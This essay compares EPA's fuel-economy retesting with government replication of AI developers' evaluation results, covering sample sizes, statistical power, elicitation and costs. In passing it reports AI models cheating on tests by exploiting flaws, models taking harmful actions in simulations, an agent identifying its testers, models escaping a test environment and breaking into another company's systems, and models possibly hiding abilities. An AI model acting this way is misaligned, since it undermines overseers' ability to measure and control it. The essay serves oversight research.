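AISI's latest published test used Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional research company, with up-to-date defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI gave each model a computer connected to the network and told it to gain administrative control of the research systems, without saying how. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI spent five months building the network, and an attack succeeded the first time it was used.

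A result like this can show that a developer has understated what its model can do. If a developer had reported that GPT-6.2 Astra could not break into a well-defended network, one successful run would have contradicted it. Failure is much weaker evidence, because GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more computing time, better tools or human guidance. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called even its positive findings "a floor, not a ceiling". So outside tests are better at showing that a model has crossed a capability threshold than at confirming that it remains below one.

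The successful runs also need careful interpretation. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, left out the human security staff that a real company might have, and disabled one Windows protection for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's router also let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Every run had the same mistake, so repeating the test on the same network would not have exposed it. Similarly, an EPA retest would not expose a manufacturer's faulty road-load figure if EPA used that figure to set its rollers.

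OpenAI says that AISI tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*. EPA's prototypes similarly differ from production cars. A released AI model can be more restricted than the version governments tested, but better tools added after release could also make it more capable.

### Counting the repeats

The nearest AI equivalent of EPA's 15 percent would be the share of a developer's reported results that an outsider has repeated. The natural place to count the reported results is the model's system card, where the developer describes its tests of a new model and their results. Neither AISI's list of publications nor NIST's page on CAISI gives this share. CAISI's figure of 40 assessments counts models or tests of models, with no total to divide it by.

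The table compares three of GPT-6 Astra's launch results, a very small sample, with work by outsiders. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* quotes all three. ARC-AGI-3, run by the nonprofit ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles that people can solve without instructions. FrontierMath, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, is a collection of very hard mathematics problems. ExploitBench tests hacking ability.

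| Launch result | Score | What outsiders did |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | ARC Prize ran the test |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 97.6% | Epoch AI accepted the tier as solved |
| ExploitBench | 100% | AISI tested hacking ability, but on its own network |

Outsiders clearly measured one of the three results, and perhaps two, so the share is between a third and two thirds. Three headline scores picked by a columnist are a poor sample of a system card, and they are the easiest results for outsiders to check, because independent organisations maintain the tests and compete to publish scores. The share is probably much lower for tests of dangerous abilities, which are used to decide whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Developers often keep the details of those tests private, partly to avoid helping criminals.

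On the published evidence, governments have repeated none of these three results. AISI published two studies of GPT-6 Astra, one on Zero Energy and one on whether it carries out unauthorised attacks in simulations, but both used AISI's own tests.

As with cars, the share tested depends on whether one counts models or reported results. Suppose that a developer releases four models in a year and reports 50 results for each, and that a government runs ten of its own tests on each model and repeats two of the reported results for each. The government could truthfully say that it tests 100 percent of the developer's models, though it repeats only 4 percent of the results. AISI and CAISI publish the kind of information that would support the first figure, but only the second is the same kind of measure as EPA's retest rate.

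Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 shows how an important claim can go without an outside check. AISI's July incident involved the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic later reported that severely harmful actions occurred in about 30 percent of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with Mythos 5, though it cautioned that the simulation does not predict how the model behaves in the real world. A regulator might most want to check this sort of figure, because a developer has an interest in showing that it has fixed a problem, but AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its release.

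### How far honest scores can differ

Even when an outsider repeats a test, the two scores can differ widely without anybody misreporting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two results for the same model on the same day, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The difference came from the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and the higher one from a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model remembers during a long task.

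The score from the standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, and the other shows what a customer with OpenAI's tools might achieve. But a gap this large would make a fuel economy retest meaningless. A car that a manufacturer rated at 40 mpg could get 25 mpg at EPA's Ann Arbor laboratory, even if both laboratories followed their procedures correctly.

The way testers score a result can matter even more than the software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Cheating included exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

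AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found this kind of cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Two testers who used the same model, tasks and software could publish very different figures if one read the records of each attempt closely and the other looked only at the final answers. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process, which a check of the booking alone would miss.

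AISI has found that raising the limit on computing power during a test changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and even how fast AI seems to be improving. A government with less money than the developer would therefore tend to get lower scores, and could wrongly conclude that the developer had exaggerated. If the developer instead wanted its model to look harmless, the government's low score would seem to confirm that.

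Results vary somewhat even when the same tester repeats the same test. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, but TRT Haber reports a run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If a model is near the limit of its ability, this variation could determine whether it finishes within a fixed budget, and so whether the tester records a success.

An AI model may also behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's software did. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment with an open-source AI agent confined to an isolated computer environment. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was. This does not show that the agent changed its behaviour, but a model that can identify the laboratory testing it has the information it would need to perform differently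 there than in the developer's own tests.

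## How many AI results a government should repeat, and which ones

Before applying EPA's 15 percent rate to AI, a government would have to decide whether to count developers, model releases or individual reported results. Each choice would lead to a very different programme.

### Developer, release or result

A government can look at every release of the most capable AI models and sample the results within each one. EPA leaves most vehicles unchecked because carmakers submit hundreds of them, but so few companies build the most capable AI models that 15 percent of those companies would be one or none. They also release few models. AISI's publications cover eight named OpenAI and Anthropic models in just under two years. Each new model can do things its predecessor could not, so finding no problems in one release is poor evidence about the next.

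If five developers each released four models a year and reported 40 results per model, there would be 800 results a year. Repeating 15 percent of them would mean 120 checks, not far from EPA's target of 150 vehicles.

A government should still interpret its repeats company by company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends auditing a company's practices as a whole, because examining one component in isolation can lead to wrong conclusions about the rest. A bug in a developer's testing software, or a habit of cutting off attempts too early, would affect the results for every model the developer releases. A government that pooled its repeats by company could notice such a fault sooner, as EPA can when it compares several of a carmaker's results with its own.

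Developers also keep changing models after launch, so the government has to decide which changes count as a new release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that it lapse once its assumptions no longer hold. EPA faces a milder version of this problem when a carmaker reuses an old test result for a new car. It allows this if the new car is expected to be at least as efficient as the old result implies. With a dangerous ability, the risk is that an old score understates what the new version can do, so an equivalent AI rule would let a developer reuse a result only if the new version is expected to be no more capable than the one tested.

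The government also needs a complete list of tests to sample from. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) required carmakers to keep a record of every fuel economy test, with its date, purpose and supervisors. Without a similar log, an AI developer could run a hacking test ten times and report only the lowest score, and a replication might well seem to confirm that score.

### Six repeats out of 40

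Assume that a developer reports 40 results for a new model and that four of them are false. A government repeats six at random, which is 15 percent, and each repeat exposes a false result for certain. The chance that it misses all four is

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 × 31/35 = 0.51

so it catches at least one 49 percent of the time. To raise that to 95 percent, it would have to repeat 21 results, more than half of them.

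| False results among the 40 | Chance that 6 random repeats catch at least one | Repeats needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 38 |
| 2 | 28% | 31 |
| 4 | 49% | 21 |
| 8 | 76% | 12 |

Random repeats work well against a developer that misreports many results but badly against one that misreports a single figure, and they work worse in both cases if a repeat can miss a false result. If each repeat of a false result has a 0.5 probability (q) of detecting it, six repeats catch at least one of the four false results only 27 percent of the time, and 21 repeats do so 71 percent of the time. Even if the government repeated all 40 results, it would have a 6 percent chance of missing all four.

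The chance of catching a false result rises over several releases. If the developer reports four false results with each of four models in a year, six random repeats per model catch at least one of the 16 about 93 percent of the time, or 72 percent when q is 0.5. A company that habitually misreports therefore runs a substantial risk of being caught at a 15 percent sampling rate, but that risk deters it only if being caught would harm it.

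### Results that decide a threshold

Some of the 40 results matter far more than others. If one hacking score determines whether a model crosses a capability threshold, a random 15 percent sample will miss it 85 percent of the time. The government should repeat that test at every release.

A government may have trouble identifying which score to repeat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median grade was 18 percent. Many of the policies described thresholds with words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. A developer with such a policy can decide after the tests how much weight to give each result.

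Stelling and colleagues apply a standard made up of if-then pairs, each requiring safeguards of a stated strength if a measured risk reaches a stated level. A government could ask each developer to write down such pairs before testing, along with which test results will feed into them. The government would then know which scores to repeat, and the developer could not later change which ones count.

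Which results to repeat also depends on how a rule combines them. Suppose that a model crosses a threshold only if it passes all three tests, and the developer reports that it passed two and failed one. One understated score is enough to keep the model below the threshold, and the government need only repeat the failed test. If passing any one test were enough to cross, a developer hiding a dangerous model would have to understate its score on every test it could pass. Exposing any one of those scores would show that the model crossed the threshold, but the government would have to repeat all three tests to be satisfied that the model was below it.

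### How many tasks a replication needs

A repeated fuel economy test gives a result within a few percent of the original. Many AI evaluations are much noisier because they have a limited number of pass-or-fail tasks. Two honest runs of the same evaluation can differ by chance by several percentage points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts a standard formula for the number of tasks needed to tell two scores apart. For a pass-or-fail test in which each run uses its own independent tasks, it reduces to

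n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v₁ + v₂) / d²

Here n is the number of tasks per run and d is the gap to be detected. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real gap of size d (the power) at 80 percent. Each v is the variance of a single task's score, which is s × (1 − s) for a success rate s and is highest, at 0.25, when s is 50 percent. With success rates near 50 percent, detecting a gap of 5 percentage points takes 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 tasks per run.

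| Tasks per run | Smallest gap detected 80% of the time | Chance of detecting a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 31 points | 7% |
| 100 | 20 points | 11% |
| 400 | 10 points | 29% |
| 1,570 | 5 points | 80% |

With 100 tasks, a government would have to measure a gap of about 14 points before it could rule out luck. If the true gap were 5 points, any replication that detected it would exaggerate it almost threefold. According to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), small experiments in language research also miss most real differences and overstate the ones they find. A regulator that accused a developer based on such a number would probably have to retract part of the accusation.

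The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but they often aren't. Miller found that the true margin of error on one reading test was three times the usual estimate, because many of its questions shared a passage. Offsetting a margin three times as large takes nine times as many questions. Hacking tasks on the same simulated network probably have a similar problem, since a model that cannot get past the first defence will fail all of them.

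Using the same tasks in both runs reduces the number of attempts needed. A hard task is hard both times, so differences in difficulty cancel out and only the luck of each attempt remains. If difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to certain, an assumption Miller uses for illustration, luck accounts for two thirds of the variance. The requirement then falls to about 1,050 attempts per run, which can be ten attempts at each of 105 tasks. This saving depends on the developer sharing its result for each task, not just the total. The comparison also shows only whether the reported score is right for those 105 tasks, not whether the tasks are a good measure of the ability.

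If a government repeats six results, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it has a 26 percent chance of at least one false alarm. When *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model scores, was used on a public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A government could follow EPA's practice and run the test again before it acts. If it required both runs to raise an alarm in the same direction, the false-alarm rate over six repeats would fall below 1 percent, but the chance of detecting a real 5-point gap would also fall, from 80 to 64 percent.

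Often the government only needs to find out which side of a threshold a model is on, not to reproduce the developer's score. If the threshold is 50 percent success and the developer reports 20 percent, 20 tasks are enough, because a model that could pass half the tasks would pass five or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. If the developer reports 45 percent, distinguishing that from 50 percent takes about 780 tasks. The government can therefore check results far from a threshold with few tasks and spend most of its testing budget on the close ones.

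### When a low score is the suspicious one

Carmakers gain from a fuel economy figure that is too high, so EPA's 1999 conditions singled out fuel economy that was higher than expected. An AI developer can gain from a result that is too high or too low, depending on what it measures.

| Reported result | What the developer may gain from a false figure | Suspicious direction |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a benchmark used in advertising | Sales and investment | Higher than expected |
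| Dangerous ability near a capability threshold | No extra safeguards, no delay | Lower than expected |
| How often safeguards fail or the model misbehaves | Fewer restrictions, reassured customers | Lower than expected |

Developers who have a motive to understate a dangerous ability may not act on it. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, presumably because customers who defend computer systems value hacking skill. The motive to understate is strongest where the ability has no market, as with help in making biological weapons, and where the score falls just short of a threshold.

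To judge whether a result is lower than expected, a government could compare the model with similar ones, as EPA does with vehicles under the Code of Federal Regulations. Suppose three existing models score 55, 58 and 61 percent on general programming and 40, 43 and 46 percent on hacking. A new model that scores 60 on programming should reach about 45 on hacking. If its developer reports 28, the test is worth repeating. The explanation may be innocent. For example, the developer may have removed hacking material from the training data. But a developer that inflated its programming score to impress customers would also raise the hacking score expected of its model, so a low hacking score would look more suspicious.

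The reversed motive also changes which result should count when two runs disagree. A carmaker whose own tests disagree can accept the lowest mpg figure, so the matching rule for a dangerous ability would let a developer accept the highest result. This makes sense because a model that has done something once can do it, while a failure may only mean that the tester did not draw the ability out.

Such a rule would be somewhat unfair to developers, since the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to luck. With three runs of 100 tasks each and a true success rate near 50 percent, the best run would average about 4 points above the true rate. A developer that objected could run more tasks, which would shrink the error.

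### Replications that start afresh

Suppose a developer tests a model for a dangerous capability, with a threshold of 50 percent. The model scores 35 percent because the developer gave it poor tools and a small computing budget. With better tools and a larger budget, it would score 60 percent. A government that reruns the test with the developer's set-up will get about 35 percent again, however many tasks it uses, just as EPA gets the same inflated mpg when it sets its rollers to a road load that the carmaker understated.

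Some replications therefore need fresh elicitation, in which the government's own staff choose the prompts, tools and budget. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of validating the ones a company has selected. The evaluators would also need more than the public version of the model, because it may refuse dangerous requests. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outside testers have sometimes received variants without such refusals.

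Fresh elicitation costs more, and its results are harder to interpret. If the government's staff get 55 percent where the developer reported 35, the reported score was too low and the model has crossed the threshold. If they get 30, they may be worse at eliciting the model's abilities than the developer's engineers, who know the model better. Fresh elicitation also cannot show whether the developer reported its own test correctly, because the new set-up could explain a different score.

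Rerunning the developer's set-up exposes a scoring error, an unlucky run or an invented number. For a result that decides whether a threshold is met, the government should do this first, then test the model again with fresh elicitation. If the rerun matches the reported score, any higher score from fresh elicitation is due to the better set-up. The developer then needs to improve how it tests, but the government has no reason to accuse it of misreporting.

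### EPA's conditions translated

EPA's five conditions for a manufacturer's repeat test apply fairly well to AI, after allowing for the reversed motive. All five were still in the Code of Federal Regulations in 2015, so EPA must have dropped the three about fuel economy in the April 2024 or February 2026 amendment.

| EPA's condition | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| The same version has failed an emission standard | An earlier model in the same family crossed a threshold, or its developer had to correct a result |
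| Emissions are high compared with the standard | The score is near a level at which the developer's own policy forbids release |
| Fuel economy is higher than expected | A dangerous ability is lower than expected, or an advertised score is higher |
| Fuel economy is close to a gas guzzler tax threshold | The score is just below a level that requires extra safeguards |
| The car may lead its class | The developer claims the best score on a benchmark, or claims to have fixed a known problem |

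The rule left the cut-off points to EPA, which could adjust them without rewriting the regulation. An AI agency would need the same freedom, since a score that is surprising one year may be ordinary the next. The agency could define "close to a threshold" by the margin of error. With 100 tasks and a reported score of 42 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 32 to 52, so the result would count as close to a threshold of 50. With 1,000 tasks, the interval would end at about 45, and the result would not count.

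Two further conditions have no close match in the car rules. One is a change in the test set-up since the previous model that could have lowered the score, such as a smaller computing budget or fewer attempts per task. The other is a test that the developer began and abandoned.

An AI developer could run some of these repeats itself, as carmakers did, while an embedded evaluator watched. That would save the government money and probably catch scoring mistakes, though not weak elicitation.

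If the government chose which results to repeat only by set conditions, ordinary results would have no chance of being repeated, so it still has to choose a share at random. In the hypothetical release below, the government can run ten repeats.

| Group | Reported results | Repeats | Chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides whether a threshold is crossed | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| Meets another condition | 9 | 4 | 44% |
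| All others | 28 | 3 | 11% |

The government should choose the last two groups at random, and only after the developer has submitted all 40 results. Three random repeats per release are too few to measure how often ordinary results are wrong. A developer with four releases a year would get 12 repeats, and if all 12 matched, its error rate could still be as high as 22 percent. Five such developers would get 60 repeats a year, and if all 60 matched, the industry's error rate for ordinary results could still be as high as about 5 percent. These limits only cover errors that a rerun can expose, and they assume that each replication is large enough to find them.

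### Cost, secrecy and delay

Large replications of the most realistic tests would be expensive. Replicating a test of 1,570 tasks would cost about $264,000 if each task cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, and 38 such replications would use up CAISI's annual budget.

Most AI tests are far cheaper, because they use questions with short answers, which cost little to run. Cost mainly rules out precise replications of long, realistic tasks, so for those a government has to settle for a few runs and read the records of each one closely. An AI law could also shift some of the cost to developers by requiring them to supply the computing time, much as carmakers must give EPA's inspectors reasonable help free of charge.

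Outside evaluators could do some of the checking. Charnock and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators conduct model evaluations. A government could then repeat a sample of the evaluators' work, though as the Gujarat audits showed, it would need to watch who chooses and pays the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body that would oversee AI auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

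Developers may not want to send an unreleased model, or the details of a dangerous test, to someone else's computers. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators work inside the developer's offices, where physical controls can be stronger than those on a remote connection. But evaluators on site may come across trade secrets unrelated to their work. Proposed remedies include supervision, vetting, limits on what evaluators can take away, and a waiting period before they can join a competitor.

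US fuel economy rules show how to deal with a company that still refuses. If a foreign country's law prevents EPA from inspecting a laboratory well enough to judge its data, EPA normally won't accept the data. An AI agency could likewise refuse to count a low score it could not check as evidence that a model is below a threshold. The developer could keep its secrets but would have to apply the safeguards.

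When a test has no standard procedure, a developer can always blame a mismatch between its score and the government's on the government's set-up. The government can narrow the dispute by requiring the developer to submit its prompts, software, computing budget and scoring rules along with the score. Carmakers must similarly describe any procedure or equipment that their application for certification did not mention. If EPA rejects their data, they can request a hearing within 30 days, and EPA must grant one if the request raises a substantial factual question. AI developers would have an even stronger claim to a hearing because their testing methods are so unsettled.

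Government tests take time, and a developer may have customers waiting. The two embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe were fairly quick. A single METR evaluator spent three weeks at Anthropic, and a team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Standard contracts and a designated contact at the company would save more time.

Another option is to adapt the conditional certificates that the Code of Federal Regulations allows for cars. An AI developer could release a model before the government finished its tests if it agreed to restrict or withdraw the model should a replication put it over a threshold. This works only while the model stays on the developer's own servers. A company can't recall published weights, so replications of open-weight models have to be done before release.

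No choice of sample or budget fully answers the objection that a capable model might hide its abilities from whoever tests it.

### A few deep replications or many shallow ones

People who favour depth can cite the embedded assessments. METR's evaluator at Anthropic examined part of the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which repeating scores from a system card would not have revealed. Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after a serious incident or a major change.

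How deep a review can go also depends heavily on access. When OpenAI investigated how its models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its team could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and think the upper two are not yet feasible. Only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception by the audited company, so a company can still deceive auditors in a deep review today.

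The argument for many shallow repeats is that they cover more results. Each one takes little work, could expose an error in another result, and helps estimate how common errors are. A government can also apply the same procedure to every developer, which makes favouritism easier to spot than in a long private review.

Whether reruns or replications find more false results depends on where the errors come from. In the earlier example of 40 results, four of them false, suppose that a replication with fresh elicitation costs three times as much as a rerun and exposes a false result 70 percent of the time. A rerun always exposes an error in running or scoring the test, but never exposes weak elicitation. The three plans below cost the same.

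| Plan | All 4 errors are in running or scoring | 1 is, and 3 are weak elicitation | All 4 are weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 reruns, chosen at random | 49% | 15% | 0% |
| 2 fresh replications, chosen at random | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 2 fresh replications, chosen from 5 suspicious results that include 3 of the false ones | 69% | 69% | 69% |

Deep checks are wasteful when the government has no idea where to look. They do much better when it has good conditions for choosing which results to check, though the 69 percent figure assumes conditions that pick out three of the four false results and wrongly pick out only two others. No agency has a record of past replications from which to build conditions that accurate. Shallow repeats of randomly chosen results could provide that record for errors in running and scoring, much as the IRS's random audits did for its secret score. Learning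 where weak elicitation is common would also require some fresh replications of randomly chosen results.

For AI, the two approaches compete less than they would for cars, because so few results affect decisions. If the industry makes 20 releases a year, as assumed, and each has three such results, a government would need to do 60 deep replications. CAISI's entire budget would allow about $167,000 for each, and AISI, with roughly eight times the money, could afford them more easily. A government that could not pay for all 60 should first drop the shallow repeats of results that are suspicious but don't affect decisions, since the developer can rerun those while an evaluator watches. It should still repeat a few results chosen at random, because otherwise developers would have no reason to worry about their ordinary results.
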